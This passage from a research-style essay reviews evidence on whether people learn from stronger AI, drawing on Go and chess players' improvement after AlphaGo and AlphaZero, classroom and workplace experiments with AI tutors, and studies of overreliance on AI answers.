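Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorizing the program's favorite moves could explain the players' improvement. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves had still improved. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred move, which should have taken them beyond anything they had memorized. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself, as if those games had been played before AlphaGo's victory. If players had only been copying new moves from programs, far fewer of their moves would then have counted as new, but the results hardly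 changed.

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive Go player and teacher, finds none of this convincing. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* explains that Go players memorize joseki, which are standard sequences for one corner, rather than whole boards, and that early in the game the corners barely affect each other. One of Vazquez Nuñez's practice games stopped matching any game in a large database at move 7, but at move 36 both players were still playing corner sequences they knew by heart. Removing the moves that match the program's first choice doesn't help much either, since early positions often have ten or more moves that are about equally good, and professionals know many of them.

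The evidence on corner sequences mostly supports this objection. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, tracked the first eight moves in each corner across nearly 70,000 professional games. The sequence that became most popular after 2017 had almost never appeared before then, and its share quickly rose to 18.7%. After 15 years at between 8% and 13%, the combined share of the four most common sequences rose to as much as 37%. Players were choosing from a smaller set of corner sequences while their games as a whole became more varied. This is possible because players can combine a few memorized corners in many ways.

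The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten sequences made up 66.8% of those started by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because programs do not explain their moves, so it takes great skill to work out what a new sequence is for and how to continue from it. That is plausible, but the best players may just spend more time memorizing.

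Improvement later in the game, where memorized sequences run out, would be better evidence of understanding, but players apparently did not improve there. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, found improvement only in each player's first 50 moves, roughly the first 100 moves of a game that usually lasts more than 200. Vazquez Nuñez puts the limit even earlier, at move 60, and argues that most of the decisive moves come after that. Professionals now play the standard sequences faster, which leaves them more time for the later moves, but they still haven't improved at those.

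This doesn't prove that they understand nothing. Players can often reuse a lesson about an opening because similar openings occur in thousands of games, while a lesson about a crowded board at move 150 may never apply again. Still, the Go studies are much better evidence that people can learn to *do* what a stronger machine does than that they learn *why* it works. In February 2026 Michelle Kim reported in MIT Technology Review that even top players don't understand all of AI's moves, in a passage that towforce (2026) posted on a chess forum. One of them told her, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension."

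### What players needed to see

For a year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, professionals could study its published games but could not run the program. Leela Zero, a free program, came out in October 2017. It showed several possible moves for any position, the chance of winning after each one, and the moves it predicted would follow. Shin, Kim and Kim compared these two periods using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Play improved very little while the professionals had only AlphaGo's moves, but improved clearly once they had Leela Zero.

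The researchers used professionals doing South Korea's compulsory military service as a comparison group. Men serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little chance to use the new programs. Their play stayed about the same while other professionals improved. The comparison isn't perfect, because soldiers could play in at most one tournament a month, so they also had less practice.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not from its moves alone, though this "reasoning" was only a list of moves with percentages attached. Leela Zero also let players try their own ideas and see how the program would refute them, which AlphaGo's published games could not do. Seeing the best moves was not enough by itself, but the study can't separate the benefit of reading the program's variations from the benefit of testing ideas against it.

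A Go program may be easier to learn from if it estimates the score in points as well as the chance of winning. The chance of winning is hard to learn from, because the same mistake can change it by very different amounts. White starts with a few extra points as compensation for going second, and on Vazquez Nuñez's computer, reducing these from 7.5 to 6.5 lowers White's chance of winning on an empty board from 60% to 44%. When one side is far ahead, a single point makes almost no difference to the chance of winning. KataGo also estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game. *Go Lives*, on Frank Lantz's newsletter, credits this with making KataGo immediately more useful for study than earlier programs, though nobody seems to have measured that effect.

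### Chess before and after computers got strong

People began learning from chess computers long before the machines played better than they did. The first commercial chess computers appeared in 1977, but a microchip shortage kept them out of the Soviet Union, as INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game* explains. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference to compare players with and without access to chess computers, drawing on data from more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Access helped players improve, mainly by giving them an opponent when good human ones were scarce.

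Computers did not completely replace human opponents, because they made different mistakes from people, and players who trained with them did not learn to exploit human mistakes. Similarly, a student who learns mathematics only from an AI's polished proofs might never find out where people usually go wrong.

Bilalić and colleagues studied how elite chess players performed once programs had caught up with them. They compared 11.6 million moves by elite players and their opponents, from 1985 to 2021, with the choices of a modern program, Stockfish. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level usually know by heart. The top 20 players became more accurate as programs became stronger, with a correlation of 0.75. But many other things improved over those decades, including access to the internet and to databases of games, so the programs may account for only part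 of the gain. The clearest jump in accuracy was among the best players under 20 in the late 1990s, when home computers and the internet arrived together.

The researchers expected another jump in the late 2010s, when programs based on neural networks transformed computer chess, but did not find one. Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, said that one of these programs had made him "a very different player in terms of style", but the top players as a group did not become more accurate. One likely reason for the contrast with Go is that chess players had already been studying with unbeatable programs for a decade, while Go professionals had never before had a stronger player to learn from.

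### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it might have discovered ideas that no person had thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas inside the program and teach them to some of the best players in the world (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

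AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, that one can use to score those numbers. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many ways the game could continue. The researchers paired the continuation it preferred with a worse one from the same position, and looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher score at every step *t*:

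$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}.$$

Here *z*⁺ is the set of numbers describing the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ is the set describing the worse one. The researchers favored weights that were mostly zero, so that each set of weights would capture one idea. Suppose only three numbers described a position, (4, 7, 2) in the preferred continuation and (4, 1, 5) in the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 7 and 1, so the idea behind the plan might be whatever the second number measures.

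Many of the lists of weights the researchers found were useless for teaching, because they applied to only one position or described something already well known. To find out which ideas could be taught, the researchers used an early, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They trained it on some positions that illustrated an idea, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To find out which ideas were new, they checked whether they could reconstruct each list more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between people. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

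Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, with four puzzles for each idea. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any written or spoken explanation or names for the ideas. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
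|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, showed no change on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero moves it farther along the same diagonal, lets Black attack it with a pawn, and only then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This apparently pointless detour weakens the defenses around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. A player who knows about the pawn can explain the plan and say when it would fail, which is much closer to understanding than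 remembering a corner sequence.

The study had no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions between them. Some of the improvement might have come from practice, from easier puzzles in the second test, or from realizing that the answers tended to be strange. Schut and colleagues mention the last possibility but doubt that it would affect players who look for unusual moves all the time. They showed that their artificial student learned less from random positions than from well-chosen ones, but they didn't run the same comparison on people. With four players and about a dozen puzzles each, the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

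### The end of centaur chess

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a program during the game. People called these partnerships centaurs, after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. For some years a good centaur could beat both the best players and the best programs, but that is no longer true.

You can see why with some made-up numbers. Suppose a program chooses a bad move in 10 of every 100 positions. A grandmaster working with it corrects six of the bad moves but replaces four good moves with bad ones, so the pair makes eight bad moves, two fewer than the program alone. Then suppose a new program chooses only one bad move in 100. If the grandmaster, who is as good at chess as before, corrects that one but still replaces four good moves with bad ones, the pair makes four bad moves, three more than the program alone.

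*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments, and found that adopting AI made people's traditional competitive skills obsolete. Stockfish is now rated about 700 points above Carlsen, roughly the difference between a grandmaster and a decent club player.

Yet people still use these programs to train. Whether a person improves the machine's result and whether the machine improves the person are separate questions. Write *M* for how well the machine plays alone and *T* for how well the person and the machine play together. The person is useful to the machine if

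$$T > M.$$

Now write *P* for how well the person plays alone. The machine has improved the person if

$$P_{\text{after}} > P_{\text{before}}.$$

In professional Go after 2017, the second inequality was true even though the programs no longer needed human help. People have less to correct in a stronger program's play, but they can also learn more from it.

When people talk about mathematics, they often confuse whether they can add to an AI's work with whether they can learn from it. In *Centaur Math*, Fortnow compared working with AI to having a pretty good PhD student who still needs direction, encouragement and verification. That describes what people could add in August 2026. Even if they eventually add nothing to the AI's work, they may still be able to learn from it. And a mathematician who picks a good problem and has an AI solve it may have made an important contribution without understanding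 the solution.

Some people neither help the machine nor learn from it. Vazquez Nuñez taught at an online Go school whose practice league had no prizes or ratings, and estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and one in ten used it constantly. According to *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, they mostly did it out of curiosity and laziness. When stuck on a difficult move, they would glance at the program already running on their other screen. Vazquez Nuñez was surprised that students who admitted this felt they were still making their own decisions and improving.

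Vazquez Nuñez compares Go players who always have the program open with students who had memorized rules and could follow each step of a proof. In a university mathematics exam, the students had to think for themselves and discovered how little they had understood. The Go players are never tested without the program. These are one teacher's impressions, but they explain how the same program could make professionals better while many amateurs learned little from it, since professionals regularly have to play without it.

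### How far the comparison reaches

Chess and Go players know exactly what they are trying to achieve, and a program can immediately estimate how much any move helps or hurts, so a professional can test a hundred ideas in an afternoon. Lean can check almost as quickly whether a step in a proof is valid, but not whether it was worth taking. Mathematicians have no comparable score for how good a definition is or how close a partial proof is to completion.

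Players also have a stronger reason to learn than mathematicians do, because tournaments ban programs and reward players for what they can do alone. Audiences still enjoy watching people play each other, but Fortnow doubts that anyone would watch in the same way mathematicians who are weaker than AI. Noah Smith is more optimistic. In *The end of the age of heroes*, he argues that society already pays mathematicians mainly because it values human understanding, and that they cost very little. He estimates that academic mathematicians in the United States earn at most $4–5 billion a year in total. If he is right, mathematicians could keep their jobs by understanding what AI discovers, but their profession would have to start rewarding that work.

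Mathematics should be easier to learn from than Go in one respect, because a proof contains a complete justification and a reader can examine any step they doubt. A Go program can show that a move leads to more wins, but it can't prove that the move is good, so a player who wants a reason has to guess.

The grandmasters in Schut's experiment had never thought of some of AlphaZero's plans, but they knew every piece and every rule, and the researchers could teach them with examples alone. Schut and colleagues point out that other subjects may need new language before people can learn what a machine has found. The Riemann proof uses so many fields that few number theorists know them all. Most of its readers will have more trouble with unfamiliar concepts than with surprising uses of familiar ones.

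## Learning mathematics with AI help: the experiments

Tournaments ban Go programs, so professionals regularly find out how well they play alone, but students who use AI may not find out what they can do alone until an exam. Most of the useful experiments on learning with AI work like an exam. Researchers let some people practice with an AI, then take it away and test everyone without it.

### Performance and learning

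Suppose two similar classes practice the same algebra problems, one with a textbook and the other with a chatbot. A week later both take a test without any help. These scores are invented:

| | Practice | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook class | 50% | 60% |
| Chatbot class | 80% | 45% |

The practice scores measure performance, which is how well people do with whatever help they have, while the test measures what they learned. The chatbot raised the class's practice scores by 30 points but lowered its test scores by 15, so a researcher who looked only at the practice scores would wrongly conclude that it had helped.

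The evidence of harm is the difference between 60% and 45%. The drop from 80% to 45% could have occurred because the test was harder than the practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this point about real courses, where homework and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so a gap between scores on the two doesn't prove that AI did harm.

*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor then moved the final exam into a supervised room, and the average fell to 49%. Many students had probably used AI on the midterm, but without a comparison class nobody can say how much less they learned because of it.

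### A plain chatbot and a tutor that gave hints

The best-known experiment with a comparison group took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025.

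Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades. Classes differed only in the practice, for which the researchers assigned some to use their books and notes, some to use a plain chatbot, and some to use an AI tutor that gave hints.

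One practice problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, so the answer has the form 2x − 3y + c = 0, and substituting the point gives c = 13. The plain chatbot had instructions to tutor students but also to do what they asked, and it usually gave the solution to anyone who asked for it. The hint tutor had the correct solution, a list of common mistakes compiled by teachers, and instructions never to reveal the full answer. If a student hadn't started, it would ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

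The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the average score of the students with books and the estimated effect of each tutor. Added together, and put on a scale of 0 to 100, they give these results:

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had used a textbook.

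The students didn't notice these effects. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the hint tutor thought they had done significantly better. The amateur Go players who glanced at a program during games also overestimated their progress.

When the researchers asked the plain GPT-4 chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They found no evidence that its reasoning errors on a practice problem carried over to students' work on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students should have found them easier to catch. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying its answers, and the most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?"

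Current models would get all of these problems right. If copying is what harmed learning, more accurate answers won't fix that, and they give students even less reason to check what they copy.

The study was limited to one school when chatbots were new, and each exam came straight after the practice. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, also told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that they tested only one tool with fairly simple instructions. The hint tutor differed from the plain chatbot both in withholding answers and in having the correct ones, so the results can't show how much each difference mattered.

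### Explanations and first attempts

The sixth premise of the argument is that good explanation moves people from deference towards learning. The Turkish experiment provides little evidence about this, because most students with the plain chatbot wanted answers, not explanations. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested the premise more directly by controlling what people saw and when.

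According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, researchers gave practice problems to about 1,200 adults recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Some people saw only the correct answer to each problem, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. Within each group, some had to try the problem before seeing the answer or any explanation, and others saw the answer first. Everyone then took a test with new problems.

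People who had read explanations did better on the test than people who had seen only answers. The benefit was largest for those who had tried the problems first. A second experiment used explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These were less useful than correct explanations but still better than a correct answer alone, perhaps because a reader can learn a method from an example even if it contains a mistake.

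These experiments date from 2023, although Kumar and colleagues published them in conference proceedings only in 2025. Today's models explain mathematics much better than the models of 2023 did, but the result about explanations has held up fairly well. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with none, though the difference between the two kinds of hints was not significant.

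*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review for the AI Hub for Education by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, covers most of the later evidence. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education they started with, only 52 could test cause and effect. One of these, a study of 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain, agrees with Kumar's experiment. Students did better with a chatbot that reasoned step by step than with one that gave only the solution.

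The evidence about trying first is weaker. In another trial from the review, 97 graduate students practiced explaining bugs in computer programs. Some could get help from GPT-4 at any time, while others had to submit their own attempt first. Having to try first improved their work during practice but made no significant difference on the test afterwards.

### Tutors in real courses

Researchers can control what people read in an hour-long experiment, but students in a months-long course can ignore a tutor or use it instead of doing something more useful. Researchers have now tested AI tutors in real courses, with very different results.

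The most encouraging trial involved 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks their teachers used Google's Guided Learning, a version of Gemini designed for teaching, in half of the mathematics lessons. Walker and colleagues report that scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. But the lessons changed in other ways too. Students worked in pairs towards goals set by the teacher and discussed the material as a class, so the AI may account for only part of the gain.

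A much larger American trial gave some of 6,997 middle-school students an AI tutor that provided hints and explanations inside a mathematics program they were already using. The tutor slowed them down, so they answered fewer questions, and they did no better overall on a later test than students without it. In classes where students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, the tutor helped with one type of problem they had practiced, but not with the test as a whole.

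Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial of an AI tutor with 2,379 undergraduates in several subjects at a large American university. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities. The researchers suggest that the tutor replaced things students would otherwise have done to learn. If so, a tutor can reduce learning even if all its explanations are excellent.

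These results don't divide neatly between optimistic and pessimistic researchers. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one person's work on two AI tutors. A little practice with one may have helped struggling middle-school students, while the other hurt college students' grades.

In a seven-week British trial, 165 students aged 13 to 15 got help with mathematics by text chat, either from a human tutor or from a Google model whose messages an expert tutor checked before sending. Students helped by the model did at least as well, and did better when they moved on to new topics. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) warns that the design gives "only a partial glimpse" of how students learn over time. To measure lasting effects, researchers would have to give each student the same kind of help for months and then use an outside test.

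The trial closest to research mathematics took place in a university course on discrete mathematics, where students learn to write proofs. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) gave some of the 148 students a chatbot and an AI tutor that commented on drafts of their proofs. Their homework improved significantly. But according to Walker and colleagues, early access to the system had no significant effect on exam scores, and students took the exams without it. Students who often asked for comments on their proofs scored higher on the final exam, but they chose to ask, and students who keep revising their proofs might have done well anyway.

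Physics has had fewer trials. In one, 50 student teachers in Germany analyzed data from physics experiments with either a chatbot or Excel. Those with the chatbot enjoyed it more and thought it more effective, but learned about as much as those with Excel.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning at work have no teacher to set exercises, and their employers often care more about the finished product than about what anyone learned from making it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. One of their two tasks was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program kept running.

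Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as possible. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested explaining concepts, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code, so syntax mistakes didn't lower anyone's score.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Anthropic reports that the AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some programmers in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

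Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
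| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. But the programmers chose how to use AI, so these scores don't show that asking for explanations makes it harmless. People who are curious about how code works may ask more questions and also learn more from any source. The groups are also tiny, and the best-scoring one had only two people.

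The comparison between people with and without AI is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned them at random. They also used screen recordings to check that the second group worked without it. In an early pilot on another recruitment site, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### Using AI to understand and using it to do the work

Walker and colleagues conclude that students are more likely to learn from AI if it helps them make sense of something new than if it does their work for them, but that neither use consistently improves learning. The 52 studies can't yet show whether any gains last, and most of the new ones are preprints that have not yet been peer reviewed.

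*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the difference between the two uses. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it in a supervised room, with or without AI. Students who had used AI scored higher on a test without it, both immediately and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted for those who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Contractor and Reyes call using AI as a tutor "augmentation", much as the argument about mathematics does. As with the programmers, though, the students chose how to use the AI.

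Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied 3.2 million interactions over ten years in ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online mathematics program. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that involve drawing on an interactive graph, which are harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time spent on word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students. It didn't detectably change in grade 5.

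Walker and colleagues report that students also got worse at word problems relative to graph problems on supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer fell by about 25%, so a student who used to get 60% of word problems right would now get about 53% right. Nobody assigned students to use AI, and the data don't record who did. But it is hard to think of anything else that would affect word problems more than graph problems, and older students more than younger ones, only after ChatGPT's release.

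Deming, an economist, is more optimistic than the Stanford reviewers. Of the 75 studies he counted, 49 were broadly positive, 16 were mixed or null, and 10 were negative. In January 2026 he had found only a few good studies, and they clearly showed that AI was harmful without guidelines or restrictions. He also considered whether researchers might be leaving bad results unpublished. Of the 14 studies that had definitely registered their plans in advance, 9 were positive, almost the same proportion as in the whole set.

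That is a good reason to think the positive results are real. But counting studies gives an hour with a chatbot the same weight as a semester's course, and even if a tutor helps in most trials, AI can still do harm if students mostly use something else. Deming himself thinks the worst way to use AI is the usual one in schools, where teachers either accept it without guidance or ban it without enforcing the ban.

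### Why it might matter who does the work

A student who tries the problem about parallel lines has to remember that such lines share a slope, decide how to use the point, and find out whether her answer is right. Each of these steps could help her learn. Recalling a fact makes it easier to recall again. Deciding how to use the point takes effort and gives her practice in what the exam will require. If she gets the sign of the slope wrong, a correction shows her something about her own thinking that a perfect solution would not.

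A student who copies 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 does none of this. If the exam then asks for the line through (1, 4) parallel to 3x + y = 2, he may not see that the answer must have the form 3x + y = c, with c = 7.

This account explains why copying was so harmful in Turkey and why Kumar's explanations worked best after an attempt. It also fits the programmers' results. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and their biggest advantage was on questions about errors. In England, 344 students aged 14 and 15 understood and remembered texts better when they took notes, with or without a chatbot, than when they used only the chatbot. They preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more.

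More effort does not always mean more learning, so the simplest version of the account is wrong. In another trial covered by the Stanford review, 199 American college students practiced with GPT-5. Some got the answer and an explanation as soon as they responded, while others first got encouragement, questions and hints. The second group reported more mental effort and did worse on the test. Researchers in Germany made some students wait ten minutes before using a chatbot to study economics, and those students learned less than students who could use it from the start.

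Effort probably helps only when people spend it on what they are trying to learn. Guessing what a tutor wants to hear takes effort but doesn't teach students about slopes. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment spent less time writing when they had AI, but more time reading and looking for information, which may be why they learned more. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) notes that handing over some mental work can leave students more room to explore ideas. One example is the student who let a calculator do the divisions while she studied the Fibonacci numbers.

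This revised account could explain any result, since one can always decide afterward that the effort was the wrong kind. A fair test must specify the right kind in advance. Researchers could give everyone the same AI and randomly assign some people to work out the key step themselves and others to read it. A month later, everyone would try new problems that depend on that step. If the readers did just as well, doing the reasoning oneself would matter much less than most teachers believe. Kumar's experiment came close to this, but it tested people soon after they practiced.

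### From students to mathematicians

Nearly all participants in these experiments were students or beginners at what they were learning. None of the studies tested research mathematicians trying to understand a new proof, so any conclusion about those mathematicians is an inference.

Mathematicians may well do better. In Sierra Leone, the students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. In a trial where American undergraduates used ChatGPT to study machine learning, those who were better at questioning the AI and checking its output learned more. Mathematicians are used to doubting arguments, and are less likely than a bored teenager to ask only for the answer.

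But programmers with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, and more than half of all the programmers had been writing code for at least seven years. A number theorist who has to learn about theta lifts to follow the Riemann proof is in a similar position, because she is an expert but new to this topic. If she also has a paper to finish, she will feel the same pressure to get the AI to do the unfamiliar part.

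The tutors in these trials also had an advantage that a tutor for a new AI proof would lack. People had understood the equation of a line for centuries, so the teachers in Turkey could write out the solution to every problem and list the usual mistakes. No such list exists for the hardest part of the Riemann proof, and the only available tutor may be the kind of AI that produced the proof.

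## When people check an AI's answer and when they accept it

A number theorist who asks an AI to explain a step of the Riemann proof wants to learn why the step works and whether to believe it. If the step is wrong, a clear explanation may help her notice the error, or it may convince her to accept a step she would otherwise have doubted.

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people use an AI's answers, mostly outside mathematics. When people accept a wrong answer, researchers call it overreliance. Anyone can avoid overreliance by rejecting everything, so a good explanation has to help people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

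### When overriding an AI helps

Suppose an AI answers a share *q* of questions correctly, and a person working alone answers a share *p* correctly. She looks at each of the AI's answers and sometimes overrides it with her own. She overrides a share *h* of the AI's wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones.

When she overrides a wrong answer, she corrects the error with probability *p*. When she overrides a right answer, she introduces an error with probability 1 − *p*. Compared with accepting everything, overriding changes the share of correct final answers by

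$$(1-q)\,h\,p - q\,f\,(1-p).$$

This is positive only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{q(1-p)}{(1-q)p}.$$

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. If she is right 60% of the time, her odds are 1.5 to 1. An AI that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, six times hers, so she has to be more than six times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

| How often the AI is right | Threshold for *h*/*f* | Most errors she can correct in 1,000 questions |
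|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 240 |
| 90% | 6 | 60 |
| 99% | 66 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 666 | less than 1 |

Suppose a person reviewing an AI's work corrects half of its wrong answers but also overrides 5% of its right ones. If the AI is 90% accurate, then over 1,000 questions she corrects 50 errors and introduces 45, a gain of 5. If it is 99% accurate, she corrects 5 and introduces about 50. She is no worse at judging answers, but her changes now reduce overall accuracy, as grandmasters' changes did in centaur chess.

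The last column of the table is for a perfect judge, who overrides every wrong answer and no right ones. As the AI improves, even she has fewer errors to correct, but she has more correct results to learn from. The case for explaining the AI's answers then rests less on catching errors and more on what people learn.

The model assumes that people do equally well on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. This overestimates their ability to correct the AI, since hard questions are probably hard for both. If the same person answered correctly only 20% of the questions that the 90% accurate AI gets wrong, while still averaging 60% overall, the threshold would rise from 6 to 16. On the other hand, the model may undervalue checking because it counts every error equally and requires the person to give an answer. A mathematician who doubts a lemma can leave it open, and catching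 one false lemma may prevent errors in every result that depends on it.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one well-defined task, such as a calculation, and stays in charge of the problem. Surrender is narrower than deference, which includes cases where a person has thought about whom to trust, as when a mathematician cites a theorem because several experts have checked it.

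Their experiments used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. About a third of them worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the tempting wrong answer about half the time. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 46% of the questions right, while those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was not. Those with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those working alone.

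In the model's terms, *h* was 20.2% and *f* was 7.3%, so people were 2.8 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. With an AI that is right half the time, the threshold for these people was about 1.2, so overriding helped and they should have done more of it. But the threshold reaches 2.8 once the AI is right about 70% of the time. With a more accurate AI than that, they would have done better to accept every answer than to override as they did. Today's chatbots almost always get such questions right.

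*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) points out that following an AI's advice is usually rational, so what looks like a failure to think may be an efficient division of labor. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts an AI answer that turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, even though accepting it was sensible. Fok and Weld prefer to judge people by whether they relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right.

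*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports experiments with 3,132 people that also measured whether they were still willing to withhold an answer. Wrong advice from an AI reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. This happened even though accurate answers earned money. The result is worrying for mathematics, where "I don't know" is the right answer to any unsettled question. A plausible argument from an AI could make people stop treating a problem as open.

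Payment and feedback can help people judge an AI's answers better. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants overrode 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and also overrode fewer of its right ones. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same participants received both the payments and the feedback, it's unclear which helped. Mathematicians rarely get feedback this fast, and an error in a published proof can go unnoticed for years.

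Cosyn and Kurd-Misto think surrender also explains why students got worse at word problems after ChatGPT came out. They argue that calculators and spreadsheets did no comparable harm because students still had to do the reasoning. That is plausible, but their data can't show how much thought students gave to an AI's answers.

### Why two judges are often worse than one

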